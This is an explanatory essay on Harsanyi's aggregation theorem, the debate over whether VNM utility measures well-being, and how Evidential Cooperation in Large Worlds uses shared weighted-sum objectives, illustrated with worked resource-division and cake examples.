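The council chooses the equal policy, which has higher total utility but 28 fewer units of well-being. A utilitarian would choose the other policy. The council's function is linear in u, but in terms of well-being it is √w for Ann plus √w for Bob, so an extra unit of well-being counts for less the better off its recipient already is. Philosophers call this view prioritarian. If u were w² instead, the council would rather give Ann 80 units of well-being and Bob none than give them 50 each. Both councils satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, so the theorem alone does not determine whether we should be utilitarians, prioritarians or something else.

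John Weymark's 1991 version of the objection doesn't require a separate quantity w. The VNM axioms restrict an agent's preferences, but they don't determine which numbers we use to describe those preferences. Squaring all of Ann's expected utilities leaves her lotteries in the same order, so the squared numbers describe her preferences equally well. If we do the same for Bob, the council's formula becomes a sum of square roots. The formula still ranks lotteries the same way, but it is no longer linear. Weymark concluded that the linearity has no significance, because the use of VNM functions "is arbitrary".

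Some of the theorem's content holds under any such change of scale. The group's ranking still comes from adding one term per person, so a choice that affects only Ann and Bob cannot depend on how well off Carol is. Many egalitarians would reject this independence, but prioritarians accept it, as utilitarians do.

### Is there a reason to prefer the VNM scale?

The philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse defended Harsanyi by appealing to the theory of measurement. According to an earlier version of Weymark's reply, Broome's basic point is that von Neumann and Morgenstern described not only a ranking of lotteries but also an operation that mixes two lotteries into a third. Broome holds that this operation makes the theory cardinal, meaning that it makes sense to compare differences in utility as well as to rank utilities.

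Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that he and Sen had ignored this feature, but denies that it gives a compelling moral reason to use the VNM scale. On the VNM scale, for example, the value of an even mixture is the average of the two values. On the squared scale, it is the square of the average of their square roots, which is clumsier but describes the mixing just as accurately. Weymark also considers another of Broome's proposals and finds that it relies on comparisons of strength of preference as well as the expected utility axioms.

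Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, suggests a more practical reason to use VNM functions. An observer who cares about people's attitudes to risk can calculate the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, a standard measure of risk aversion, from their VNM functions, and would get the wrong number from any other kind. But this makes the VNM scale convenient rather than necessary, because the observer could first convert the other function back into a VNM function, as d'Aspremont and Mongin acknowledge.

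A measure of risk aversion need not measure how strongly people want things. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa warned in 1957 that it is a fallacy to infer the second from the first. Mongin reports that the evidence is mostly against the inference too, because VNM functions do not represent strength of preference well when experimenters elicit it separately. Harsanyi disagreed with this mainstream view. He thought that we observe choices under risk precisely to learn how much importance a person attaches to each outcome. Mongin concludes that only a normative claim could justify the inference, since neither logic nor the evidence does.

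In his direct reply to Sen, Harsanyi argued that if individuals and policymakers all follow the axioms, policy will maximize a weighted sum of VNM utilities, whatever anyone calls them. He called denying that these utilities measure welfare a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". He was right about what the council will do, since it picks the equal policy under either description. But Sen was asking whether that choice maximizes well-being, and it does not if well-being is measured on the scale w.

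Greaves offers a better defense of Harsanyi. A cube that is "twice as big" as another could have twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, because the ordinary meaning of "big" only determines which of two cubes is bigger. Greaves tentatively suggests that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before decision theory. People could say which of two lives was better for the person living it, but the word's meaning did not determine how much better. If so, the dispute with Sen is "a semantic storm in a teacup", because Harsanyi was making a vague term precise, as physicists did when they had to choose between two meanings of "mass" after relativity.

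Given Greaves's argument, anyone who believes in the scale w has to explain why a well-being of 100 is four times as far from 0 as 25 is, when it is only twice as far on the scale derived from Ann's choices between lotteries. Greaves knows of three ways to construct a scale like w without using VNM utility. One counts the distinguishable steps between two levels of happiness, and another uses whatever physical quantity in the brain underlies happiness. Both assume that well-being consists of happiness. The third adds up separate components of a life, such as health and education, but it works only if the components contribute independently, which is implausible. These problems don't prove that no such scale exists, but a prioritarian still has to give an account of it, and so does a utilitarian who sides with Sen.

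### A utilitarian who has to rank lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin accept Sen's demand for an independent concept of well-being and try to show that the theorem can meet it. An earlier strategy was to assume that people's choices between coin tosses reveal the differences in well-being between outcomes, which they call question-begging. Instead, they start with a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that are certain by total well-being and has no view yet about risk. They assume that each person's preferences rank these outcomes in the same order as her well-being does. This allows u = √w or any other increasing function of w.

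The defence rests on what Fleurbaey and Mongin call Assumption H, which states that the utilitarian's ranking can be extended from certain outcomes to lotteries in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference. They argue that Harsanyi could hardly object, since he imposes these conditions on every social observer, and that Sen does not challenge the conditions themselves in his criticism.

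With two people, the proof goes roughly as follows. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking has a VNM utility function that is a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's. For certain outcomes, this function must also rank by total well-being, so it equals f(w_A + w_B) for some increasing function f. Ann's weighted utility depends only on her own well-being, and Bob's only on his, so we can write them as g(w_A) and h(w_B). Up to a constant, which we can set to zero,

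f(w_A + w_B) = g(w_A) + h(w_B).

If Ann's well-being rises by one unit, the right-hand side increases by an amount that depends on her starting level but not on Bob's, while the left-hand side increases by an amount that depends only on the starting total. Changing Bob's level changes that total without affecting the increase on the right, so f must rise by the same amount from any starting total. With continuity, this makes f a straight line, and g and h are then straight lines with the same slope. So each person's well-being is a VNM utility function for that person.

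So any observer, utilitarian or not, who satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of well-being. Strong Pareto makes the weights positive, but they may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view. The proof also requires that people's well-being vary independently. This condition is easy to meet with private goods, because throwing away some of Ann's goods affects only Ann, but with purely public goods it fails if any two people are alike.

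Assumption H fails in the earlier example. A utilitarian is indifferent between giving Ann 100, giving Bob 100 and giving them 50 each. If u = √w, a function that respects Pareto indifference must weight Ann and Bob equally for the first two options to tie. The totals are then 10, 10 and about 14.1, so the even split does not tie with the others, and no extension of the utilitarian ranking can satisfy both conditions.

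Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that none of their assumptions implies by itself that VNM utility measures well-being. But given the others, Assumption H holds only if VNM utility does measure well-being. Conversely, if everyone's well-being is a VNM utility function, ranking lotteries by expected total well-being satisfies H. A utilitarian who believes that Ann's caution distorts the value of her prospects will therefore reject H. Such a utilitarian maximizes expected well-being and, on Ann's behalf, prefers the coin toss between 0 and 100 to a certain 25, although Ann is indifferent.

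Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would dismiss H as irrelevant, and they regard doubting the VNM axioms or the Pareto principle for groups as a more serious way to resist the argument. Overriding Ann's caution means rejecting the Pareto principle. How paternalistic this seems depends on what her ranking represents. Greaves takes each person's ranking to order lotteries by how good they are for that person, whether or not she prefers them. On this reading, one can't justify overriding Ann's ranking by saying that she is too timid to know what is good for her, because the ranking already excludes such mistakes. The defence is considerably stronger for such rankings than for actual preferences.

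### Weights that do not follow people's tastes

Sen's criticism of the weights still needs an answer. Harsanyi's theorem applies to a single profile, which is a list of utility functions, one per person. It doesn't require the weights to stay the same when the profile changes. If Ann takes up swimming and her utility function changes, a council could start giving her five times Bob's weight.

Mongin's multi-profile version excludes this. It concerns a rule that assigns a group ranking of lotteries to every possible profile of VNM utility functions. The rule must satisfy Pareto indifference, and every group ranking must satisfy the VNM axioms. Mongin adds independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the group's ranking of two lotteries depend only on the individuals' utilities for those two. If there are at least three outcomes, the same weights then apply to every profile,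 and they are unique up to a common factor.

The new condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, connects one profile to another. Suppose lotteries p and q give Ann and Bob the utilities (1, 0) and (0, 3) this year. Next year their tastes are different, and lotteries r and q give them the same two pairs. Mongin constructs a third profile in which p and r both have utilities (1, 0) and q has (0, 3). Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group to rank p and q there as it does this year, and r and q as it does next year. Pareto indifference requires it to be indifferent between p and r. So the group must rank r against q next year as it ranks p against q this year. Repeating these steps shows that the group's ranking depends only on the utility numbers, and the VNM axioms then imply that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of those numbers.

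Using many utility profiles instead of one answers Sen's objection that the weights depend on the profile. It also repairs Harsanyi's treatment of equal weights. In 1977, Harsanyi derived them by requiring the social welfare function to be symmetric between individuals. Mongin replies that, with one profile, the form of this function depends on the utilities in that profile, so it could be symmetric only by chance. With many profiles, an explicit anonymity condition makes the weights equal.

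However, Mongin's rule takes utility numbers as input, not just preferences. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by 100 can change the group's ranking, as it did in the town's choice between park and library, so the numbers must already be comparable between people. Broome traces this assumption to completeness, because a group that can rank every pair of options can also rank those in which Ann gains and Bob loses. Mongin agrees that the premises contain a hidden assumption of comparability, but doubts that any single premise contains it. He also leaves open whether the numbers measure strength of preference, so the objection about well-being remains.

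### Welfare and bargaining

A moral theory that tells us to maximize total welfare has to answer that objection, but a bargain between agents who want their preferences satisfied doesn't. Under ECL, an agent may value art on planets she will never see, and her utility function ranks outcomes by that art whether or not it makes her life go better. VNM utility is the relevant quantity for her because it determines which risky compromises she prefers.

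Well-being would even be the wrong quantity to use in a compromise. Suppose a compromise offers Ann a well-being of 36 for certain, and a mediator proposes replacing it with the coin toss between 0 and 100. Her expected well-being rises from 36 to 50, but her expected utility falls from 6 to 5, so she will refuse if only her preferences count. Weymark's point about squared utilities is not a problem here either, because the parties care about which options the compromise selects, not about the form of its formula. And since a bargain serves the parties' actual preferences, its weights need not stay the same if those preferences change.

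If well-being is comparable between people, it provides a common unit, and a utilitarian can count each unit equally. Bargainers who share only a list of preferences lack this advantage, and without more information they can do little. Mongin proves that if a rule satisfies Strong Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives, and its rankings do not change when someone rescales one party's utilities, then it has a dictator, a party whose strict preferences the group always follows.

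The parties have to consider more than the two lotteries they are comparing if they want to avoid a dictator without relying on arbitrary units. Peitler and Schlag do this by setting each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1. Bargainers could also measure each party's gain from the disagreement point.

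## The argument for one shared objective across the multiverse

Parties who compromise without contact need an objective from which each can work out what to do for the others. Oesterheld argues that they get the full gains from trade only if everyone maximizes the same impartially weighted sum of utility functions. Harsanyi's theorem supports using a weighted sum, but it doesn't show that different agents should use the same weights. Treutlein later proved that they should under certain conditions.

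The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) includes both works in its list of ECL research and also hosts Oesterheld's paper. CLR's *Overview* says that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities". According to CLR's *Research*, most of its current work is on the personas of language models and on safe Pareto improvements (changes to agents' bargaining strategies that make every party better off whatever strategies they started with).

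### Choosing an objective instead of an act

Oesterheld treats the compromise as a game between agents whose decisions correlate. Each player's options are the strategies she could pursue in her own part of the universe. Evidential reasoning was easy for the twenty near-copies because they had only two cases to compare.

The calculation is much harder for the three cake owners. If player 1 sends strawberry cake to player 2, the matching act might be to send back the same amount of vanilla, the same share of player 2's stock, or whatever player 1 would enjoy equally. Player 1 needs a probability for every combination of strategies, conditional on each thing player 1 might do, to compute an expected utility. Knowing that all three reason alike does not supply these probabilities.

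Treutlein points out that the problem is also circular. Player 2 is trying to work out the same thing about player 1, and what player 2 does may depend on how player 1 is committed to respond. So player 1 cannot first settle the probabilities and then choose. Even if the probabilities were settled, many compromises would remain possible. Treutlein studies the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's concept of dependency equilibria, which are joint beliefs about everyone's actions under which each player's actions maximize her expected utility, conditional on her taking them. Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to the one in which each player serves only her own values can be such an equilibrium, including outcomes that waste much of the possible gain.

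Oesterheld proposes replacing the calculation with a simpler criterion. The agents adopt a compromise utility function u*, which assigns a score to every combination of strategies. Each agent then finds the combination with the highest expected score and carries out her own part of it. The agents now need to choose the same function, and that choice depends less on who owns which cake. Oesterheld concedes that if we choose some u*, everyone else does not necessarily choose the same one.

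Later authors take similar approaches. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden counts deciding by a certain procedure as an action, since it is clearer what the same procedure would be for someone in a different position. His procedure looks for a joint policy that every party expects to gain from and can easily settle on, for example because it is fair and Pareto optimal. Suppose one player can pay $1 to give another $5, while the second can send the first any sum. Each thinks the other is 50 percentage points more likely to follow the procedure if they follow it themselves. If the second player sends $2.33, the first pays $1 for an expected gain of half of $2.33, and the second pays $2.33 for an expected gain of half of $5. Each expects to come out about $0.17 ahead, so this is a natural deal even though the two players do quite different things.

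### Assumption A

Oesterheld places one condition on u*, the objective that an agent adopts in order to take others into account. This condition, which he calls Assumption A, is the semistrong Pareto condition. It requires u* to rank lottery P at least as high as lottery Q whenever every party does. Oesterheld thinks we lose almost nothing by accepting it. It only stops us from giving something up to switch from P to Q when everyone likes P at least as much, and accepting it leads agents who reason like us to accept the same restriction.

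The argument also assumes that both the parties' preferences and the compromise preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. Oesterheld thinks continuity is the axiom most likely to be violated, for example by a party that gives one good absolute priority over others. For such a party, he suggests leaving the lower-ranked goods out of the compromise, because under uncertainty the party's choices usually depend only on the top-ranked good.

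By Harsanyi's theorem, u* is then equivalent to λ1·u1 + ... + λn·un for some weights that are zero or positive.

### How the objective divides into local ones

A joint plan can fail badly if some party does not follow it, and agents who cannot talk and who know different things are unlikely to arrive at the same plan. Oesterheld shows that they don't need one if their utilities are additively separable. With two agents, let u12(a2) be what party 1 gets from agent 2's action, and so on. Then

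u* = λ1·[u11(a1) + u12(a2)] + λ2·[u21(a1) + u22(a2)].

Grouping the terms by agent instead of by party gives

u* = [λ1·u11(a1) + λ2·u21(a1)] + [λ1·u12(a2) + λ2·u22(a2)].

The first bracket depends only on agent 1's action and the second only on agent 2's, so each agent maximizes u* by maximizing her own bracket. The same regrouping works for any number of agents. Each agent has to know the weights and how her action affects each party, but she doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do. Parties whose values don't separate this way may also need to coordinate.

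Treutlein adapts an example from Stuart Armstrong in which Alice and Bob live in different parts of the universe and have 10 and 5 units of some resource. Each can spend it on Alice's goals or on Bob's. Every unit that either agent spends on Alice gives her 1 unit of utility. Bob's returns diminish, so that x units spent on him by either agent give him √(2x). If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

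Suppose an agent's objective gives Alice's utility a weight of 1 and Bob's a weight of λ. If Alice spends x on Bob, her local objective is

(10 − x) + λ·√(2x).

An extra unit spent on Bob adds λ/√(2x) to this and takes away 1, so she should stop when √(2x) = λ. She then spends λ²/2 on Bob and gives him λ units of utility. Bob's calculation is the same, except that he has 5 units to divide. Neither has to know what the other is doing.

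### One agent's weights and everyone's weights

Nothing so far implies that Alice and Bob should use the same λ. Harsanyi's theorem concerns the preferences of a single group or agent, and Assumption A, like any semistrong Pareto condition, lets an agent give all the weight to herself. If Alice and Bob each adopt their own utility function as u*, they end up with 10 and 3.16 instead of the 11 and 4 they could have had.

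Similar reasoning does not guarantee similar weights either. If Alice counts her own goals double and Bob reasons as she does, he will count *his* own goals double. They follow the same rule but maximize different functions. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* describes a less obvious version of this mistake, which it calls "superrationalizing". People with popular values may be content with a rough estimate of what would benefit everyone, because rough estimates tend to favour popular values. People with unusual values have no such reason and may instead choose a method that favours themselves, in which case the first group is wrong to expect their cooperation.

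Oesterheld argues against biased weights because they leave gains from trade unused. Agents who still maximize different functions could trade again, and keep trading until they all maximized roughly the same impartial sum. In his example, two agents in symmetrical positions can each take x units of utility for themselves or give the other slightly more than x. If both favour themselves, they will always refuse to make some gifts that would benefit both if exchanged. For instance, agents who count themselves double would each keep 10 units rather than give 15, so each would end up with 10 instead of 15.

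Oesterheld is "moderately confident" that every compromise with biased weights is Pareto-suboptimal, but says he has no formal proof. The claim is false without further conditions. If each of the two agents could only keep 10 for itself or give the other 30, both would give even if each counted its own utility double, so the bias would leave neither worse off. Bias is wasteful only if the agents face some choice that they would make differently with impartial weights.

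### Why efficient agents share their weights

In the game with Alice and Bob, the cost of using different weights is easy to calculate.

| | Alice spends on Bob | Bob spends on himself | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each serves only their own goals | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Alice uses λ = 1, Bob uses λ = 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Both use λ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Both use λ = 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 6 |

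Moving from the second row to the third gives Alice an extra unit of utility without reducing Bob's. With weights of 1 and 3, Alice can produce slightly more utility for Bob by giving up 1 unit of her own per unit of his, while Bob gives up 3 units of Alice's utility for each further unit he produces for himself. If Alice produces a little more of Bob's utility and Bob produces the same amount less, his total stays the same and hers rises. They can keep gaining this way until both give up Alice's utility at the same rate, which happens at λ = 2. More generally, as long as neither runs out of resources, Alice's utility is lower than it would be if both used the average of the two weights, by a quarter of the squared difference between the weights.

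The best combinations of utilities that Alice can produce on her own form a curve, and the slope at each point is the rate at which she can exchange her utility for Bob's. If she maximizes a weighted sum, she chooses the point where the slope matches her weights. Bob does the same on his own curve. If the slopes at their chosen points differ, both can gain by moving in opposite directions along their curves.

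Treutlein generalizes this to any number of agents with additively separable utilities, each of whom maximizes some weighted sum. If all agents use the same weights and every weight is positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal. If the boundary of what each agent can contribute is smooth and some agents use different weights, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. (Multiplying all of an agent's weights by the same factor does not count as a difference.)

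The first half follows because u* is a sum that divides into parts, and when each agent maximizes her own part, together they maximize the whole. An outcome that was better for someone and worse for no one would have a higher sum, so no such outcome is possible.

For the second half, suppose that the outcome is Pareto optimal.

1. The set of attainable utilities is convex, so a plane can rest against it at the chosen outcome. The direction of this plane gives a set of weights, and the outcome maximizes the sum with those weights.
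2. Because utilities are separable, each agent's contribution must also maximize that sum, out of everything she could contribute. Otherwise she could raise the total by changing her contribution.
3. Each agent's contribution also maximizes the sum with her own weights, since that is how she chose it.
4. Only one plane can rest against a smooth boundary at a given point, so her own weights must match the weights from step 1.

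This holds for every agent, so they all have the same weights.

Step 4 fails where the boundary has a corner, because many planes can rest against it there. Bob reaches a corner when he runs out of resources. At any λ above √10 he spends all 5 units on himself, so weights of 4 for Alice and 6 for Bob lead to the same efficient outcome as a shared weight of 4. The choice between keeping 10 and giving 30 also creates a corner. Treutlein expects the result to carry over to some degree, with corners allowing slightly different weights. But the range can be wide. In the example of keeping 10 or giving 30, each agent could weight its own utility almost three times as heavily as the other's and still lose nothing. He defends smoothness by suggesting that real agents have a continuum of options. This is plausible for a civilization that can divide its resources among thousands of projects, but less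 so for one whose influence depends on a few large decisions. Linear values cause a different problem. They produce straight stretches of the boundary, where agents with the same weights may be indifferent between many actions.

Smoothness also means that an agent who has so far served only her own goals can help someone else a little while giving up almost none of her own utility. Treutlein connects this to the economist Robin Hanson's idea of "marginal charity". For example, Alice can give Bob 0.2 units of utility by giving up 0.02 of her own. How far such gains extend depends on the shape of the curves. If they bend sharply near the starting point, an efficient compromise differs little from no compromise.

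A compromise with shared weights can still leave someone worse off. With λ = 3 for both, the outcome is Pareto optimal, but Alice gets 6 instead of the 10 she would have had on her own. Treutlein requires a compromise to leave every party better off, so the parties still have to find shared weights that achieve this.

### Efficiency and group rationality

Harsanyi's argument assumes that a group has preferences over lotteries and that these satisfy the VNM axioms. Treutlein's doesn't require the group to have preferences, only that its members don't pass up an outcome that is better for one of them and worse for none. Someone who rejects Harsanyi's premise of collective rationality could still agree that Alice and Bob should not settle for 10 and 4 when they could have 11 and 4.

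However, efficiency gives a weaker conclusion in one respect. Harsanyi's weights apply to every lottery the group could face, while the weights in Treutlein's proof describe one outcome in one set of options. If Alice and Bob choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over the no-compromise outcome, their choice in the game above corresponds to a shared λ of about 1.92. If Bob had 10 units of the resource instead of 5, it would correspond to about 2.72. Both outcomes are efficient, but they maximize different weighted sums.

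The parties need constant weights if they consider all their decisions together. Suppose Alice and Bob play the game twice, using λ = 1 the first time and λ = 3 the second. They waste resources for the same reason as when they used different weights within one game, since giving Bob one more unit of utility takes less of Alice's utility in the first game than in the second. Using λ = 2 both times would give Bob the same total and Alice 2 more units. So efficiency supports a single lasting objective for agents who settle on a policy for all their decisions at once, provided that utilities are separable across decisions too. Treutlein models ECL as such a one-off commitment.

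### Whether each agent has a reason to take part

An outcome can be efficient for a group even though some members would do better in a smaller one. Finnveden gives an example with three players who care only about money and can transfer it to each other. Player 1 has a button that takes $1 each from players 1 and 3 and gives $3 to player 2. Player 2's button takes $1 each from players 2 and 3 and gives $3 to player 1. Player 3's button takes $1 from player 3 and gives $1 to each of the others. If only players 1 and 2 press their buttons, they gain $2 each and player 3 loses $2. If all three press, the total gain is $3, the highest available. But players 1 and 2 can get $4 between them without player 3, so matching that would leave player 3 with a $1 loss. The efficiency argument therefore shows that the members of a compromise should use the same weights, but not that everyone should be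 a member.

Imperfect correlation raises a further difficulty, since much of Oesterheld's analysis assumes that the agents' decisions match perfectly. Finnveden imagines an agent who wants paperclips and can make one for $6, or a staple for $1. Elsewhere, an agent who wants staples can make either item for $6. The first can therefore make six staples instead of one paperclip, and the second can make one paperclip instead of one staple. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. With only two agents, some version of the deal benefits both if the product of the two correlations and the two exchange rates exceeds 1. Here it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so they have no reason to trade.

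In a large universe, each agent also has many counterparts with the same values. If following the deal makes those counterparts 20 percentage points more likely to follow it too, then nearly all the gains and losses come from other agents' decisions. The product, 0.06, now has to exceed only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so a deal is possible. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how strongly agents correlate with those who have other values, relative to how strongly they correlate with those who share their own.

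This creates a problem for impartial weights. In a symmetrical version, both groups are equally large and either can give up 1 unit of its own utility to create r units for the other. Under equal weights, an agent should help whenever r is above 1. But if correlations between the groups are half as strong as correlations within them, an agent expects to gain from following the deal only if r is above 2. When r is 1.5, everyone would be better off if everyone helped, yet each agent expects to lose by her own standards if she helps. An evidential reasoner would therefore behave as if her own goals counted double, which is the kind of bias that Oesterheld wants to rule out.

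DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. He doubts that ECL should guide humans or early AI systems, and probably advanced superintelligences too. In the symmetrical example, if correlations within a group were ten times as strong as correlations between groups, helping the other group would be worthwhile only if it did them more than ten times as much good as the same effort would do for one's own goals.

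## Linear values and all-or-nothing allocations

A party has linear values if every further unit of a resource is worth as much to it as the one before. Oesterheld's three cake owners have linear values, since each owner's utility grows in proportion to the cake she eats. A weighted sum is then of little use for dividing their gains.

### Why each resource goes to one party

If a party's utility is linear in some resource, each unit gives it the same utility, v, however much it already has. If the party's weight is λ, each unit it receives adds λ·v to the weighted sum. Maximizing the sum therefore gives the entire supply to the party with the highest λ·v, even if another party's is only 1% lower.

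In *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing*, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi (2019) have Alice and Bob divide a farm, a house and a car, any of which they could share. Alice values them at 4, 2.5 and 1, and Bob values them at 1.25, 2 and 5. If Alice's weight is 1, the weighted sum is higher when Bob gets an object than when Alice does if his weight exceeds the ratio of her value for the object to his. This ratio is 0.2 for the car, 1.25 for the house and 3.2 for the farm.

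| Bob's weight | Bob gets | Alice's utility | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Nothing | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 1.25 | Car | 6.5 | 5 |
| 1.25 to 3.2 | Car and house | 4 | 7 |
| Above 3.2 | Everything | 0 | 8.25 |

Raising Bob's weight from 0.3 to 1.2 doesn't change the division, but raising it from 1.24 to 1.26 gives him the whole house. Alice and Bob can share the house only if his weight is exactly 1.25, and then every way of sharing it gives the same weighted sum. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi prove more generally that a division is Pareto optimal if and only if there are positive weights for which each object goes only to parties whose weighted value for it is the highest.

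The blog post *Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian* describes a Cookie Monster who gets so much utility from each cookie that maximizing the sum of utilities gives him nearly everything. When everyone has linear values and wants the same resource, the party with the highest weighted value gets all of it, even if the next party's is only slightly lower.

### Three players and two flavours

In the cake game, s strawberry cakes and v vanilla cakes are worth s + 2v to player 1, 4s + v to player 2 and s + v to player 3. Player 1 starts with one cake of each flavour, player 2 with three vanilla cakes and player 3 with one strawberry cake, so without trade their utilities are (3, 3, 1). The division that Oesterheld suggests gives them (5, 4, 2). Players 1 and 3 can improve on it by swapping one of player 1's strawberry cakes for one of player 3's vanilla cakes. Player 1 then has three vanilla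 cakes, player 2 has one strawberry cake and player 3 has one of each, which gives utilities of (6, 4, 2).

With equal weights, player 2 instead gets both strawberry cakes and player 1 gets all four vanilla cakes, for utilities of (8, 8, 0), and player 3 loses the only cake she had. Raising her weight does not improve her share gradually. In the next table, player 1 has a weight of 1 and player 2 has a weight of ½.

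| Player 3's weight | Strawberry goes to | Vanilla goes to | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | Player 2 | Player 1 | (8, 8, 0) |
| 2 | Players 2 and 3, in any proportion | Players 1 and 3, in any proportion | Many possibilities, including (6, 4, 2) |
| 2.01 | Player 3 | Player 3 | (0, 0, 6) |

Player 3 would gain from having two cakes, but her share jumps from none to all six.

Only the weights (1, ½, 2), or multiples of them, make (6, 4, 2) optimal. Player 3 gets some of each flavour, so her weighted value must equal player 2's for strawberry and player 1's for vanilla. The weighted sum is then 6 + ½·4 + 2·2 = 12. But it is also 12 at (8, 8, 0), at (0, 0, 6) and at every other division in which player 1 gets no strawberry and player 2 gets no vanilla, so maximizing the sum does not single out the good division (6, 4, 2).

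This explains Oesterheld's remark that no weights reliably produce gains for everyone in this game. Unless two players' weighted values tie, each flavour goes entirely to one player, so at least one of the three players gets no cake. With a tie, everyone can gain, but the same weights also allow divisions in which someone loses. Whenever there are more parties than kinds of resource, some party gets nothing unless the weights produce exact ties.

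Giving each flavour entirely to one player does no harm by itself. Suppose player 3 leaves the game and takes her cake with her. Maximizing the weighted sum now gives the remaining strawberry cake to player 2 and all four vanilla cakes to player 1, as long as player 2's weight is between a quarter of player 1's and twice player 1's. The utilities rise from (3, 3) to (8, 4), and the weights don't have to be set precisely. It would be wasteful for both players to eat some of each flavour. Player 3 can object to (8, 8, 0) because her own share is worth less to her than the cake she brought.

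### Breaking ties separately

Even if the players agree to aim for (6, 4, 2), they still have to decide who sends which cake to whom. Each of the following plans achieves (6, 4, 2).

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Keeps vanilla, sends strawberry to 2 | Sends two vanilla to 1 and one to 3 | Keeps strawberry |
| Plan B | Keeps vanilla, sends strawberry to 3 | Sends two vanilla to 1 and one to 3 | Sends strawberry to 2 |
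| Plan C | Sends vanilla to 3 and strawberry to 2 | Sends three vanilla to 1 | Keeps strawberry |

Suppose player 1 follows plan A, player 2 follows plan C and player 3 follows plan B. Each plan would have led to utilities of (6, 4, 2) if all three players had followed it. Instead, players 1 and 2 get all the cake, and the utilities are (8, 8, 0).

Treutlein gives an abstract example of the same failure. Two players can each produce any pair of utilities that adds up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5) or (2, −1). They aim for a total of (1, 1), and without a compromise they would get (0, 0). Player 1 chooses (2, −1), which would reach the target if player 2 chose (−1, 2). Player 2 chooses (0.5, 0.5), which would reach it if player 1 did the same. The total is (2.5, −0.5), so player 2 is worse off than without a compromise. The example assumes the disagreement point of (0, 0). If each player could instead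 keep one unit of utility, they would already be at (1, 1) and have no reason to trade. The cake game doesn't depend on such an assumption, because the players gain by exchanging flavours.

Two of Treutlein's results, both for additively separable utilities, limit the harm from players choosing different plans. According to his Proposition 18, the outcome is Pareto optimal if every player does her part of some plan that reaches the same Pareto optimal target, even if the plans differ. The target maximizes some weighted sum, so in any plan that reaches it, each player maximizes her own part of that sum. Combining parts from different plans therefore still maximizes the sum, and the outcome is Pareto optimal if the weights are positive. In the cake game, mixing the three plans left the weighted sum at 12, so no cake was wasted, although player 3 got none.

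Proposition 19 states that players who mix plans are certain to reach the target itself when the set of attainable utilities is strictly convex, meaning that its boundary has no straight stretches. Suppose that two combinations of plans led to different utilities. Both would maximize the same weighted sum, and so would every lottery between them. These lotteries would form a straight stretch of the boundary, which strict convexity rules out. Linear values never meet this condition, because they give the set flat sides.

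### Are ties rare?

Treutlein doubts that players will often face this problem. First, they may find one plan more natural than the others, as (0.5, 0.5) is in his example. Second, two players can miss the target by mixing plans only if each player's individual boundary has a straight stretch and the two stretches have the same slope. A boundary has at most countably many straight stretches, so an exact match between two unrelated boundaries would be very unlikely. He presents this second argument as an intuition and has not formalized it.

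The intuition fails when values are exactly linear, because the boundaries are then related. For vanilla cake, the slope depends on who eats the cake, not on who sends it. Players 1 and 2 both own vanilla cake, and either can use a cake to give player 1 two units of utility or player 3 one unit. So their boundaries have stretches with the same slope. This happens whenever two agents hold the same kind of resource and can use it equally well for the same parties.

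The players are looking for an efficient division that benefits all three of them, and in the cake game every such division involves a tie. Any successful method of choosing weights will therefore lead them to a tie, even though only a vanishing fraction of all possible weights produce one.

Ties are also rare in the setting of Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, who show that cases in which two parties value several objects in the same ratio have measure zero. Values picked at random would almost never produce such a case. But six cakes in two flavours do, as do any resources that come in many identical units.

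### Agreeing on a division

The players could choose a division first and derive the weights from it. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. He thinks it could serve as a focal point, a solution that parties choose independently because it stands out. In the cake game, it gives player 1 about 2.4 vanilla cakes, player 2 about 1.7 strawberry cakes and player 3 the rest, for utilities of roughly (4.83, 6.67, 1.92). The weights that support this division are again (1, ½, 2), so a player who knew only the weights could not work out the division.

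*Let's pretend that you are a utilitarian* offers a way to break the tie. The post starts from an agreed zero point for each person and chooses the units so that everyone gets a utility of 1 at the Nash solution. It proves that this solution maximizes both the sum of the utilities and the lowest utility. If we take the disagreement point as zero in the cake game, the three rescaled gains add up to 3 in every tied division, but only the Nash solution gives each player 1, so maximizing the lowest gain selects it. However, a comment under the post points out that several strategies may still lead to the same utilities.

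The cake owners can avoid mixing plans by treating every cake of the same flavour alike, whoever owns it. To reach (6, 4, 2), they should split each strawberry cake equally between players 2 and 3, and give three quarters of each vanilla cake to player 1 and a quarter to player 3. This corresponds to the choice of (0.5, 0.5) in Treutlein's example.

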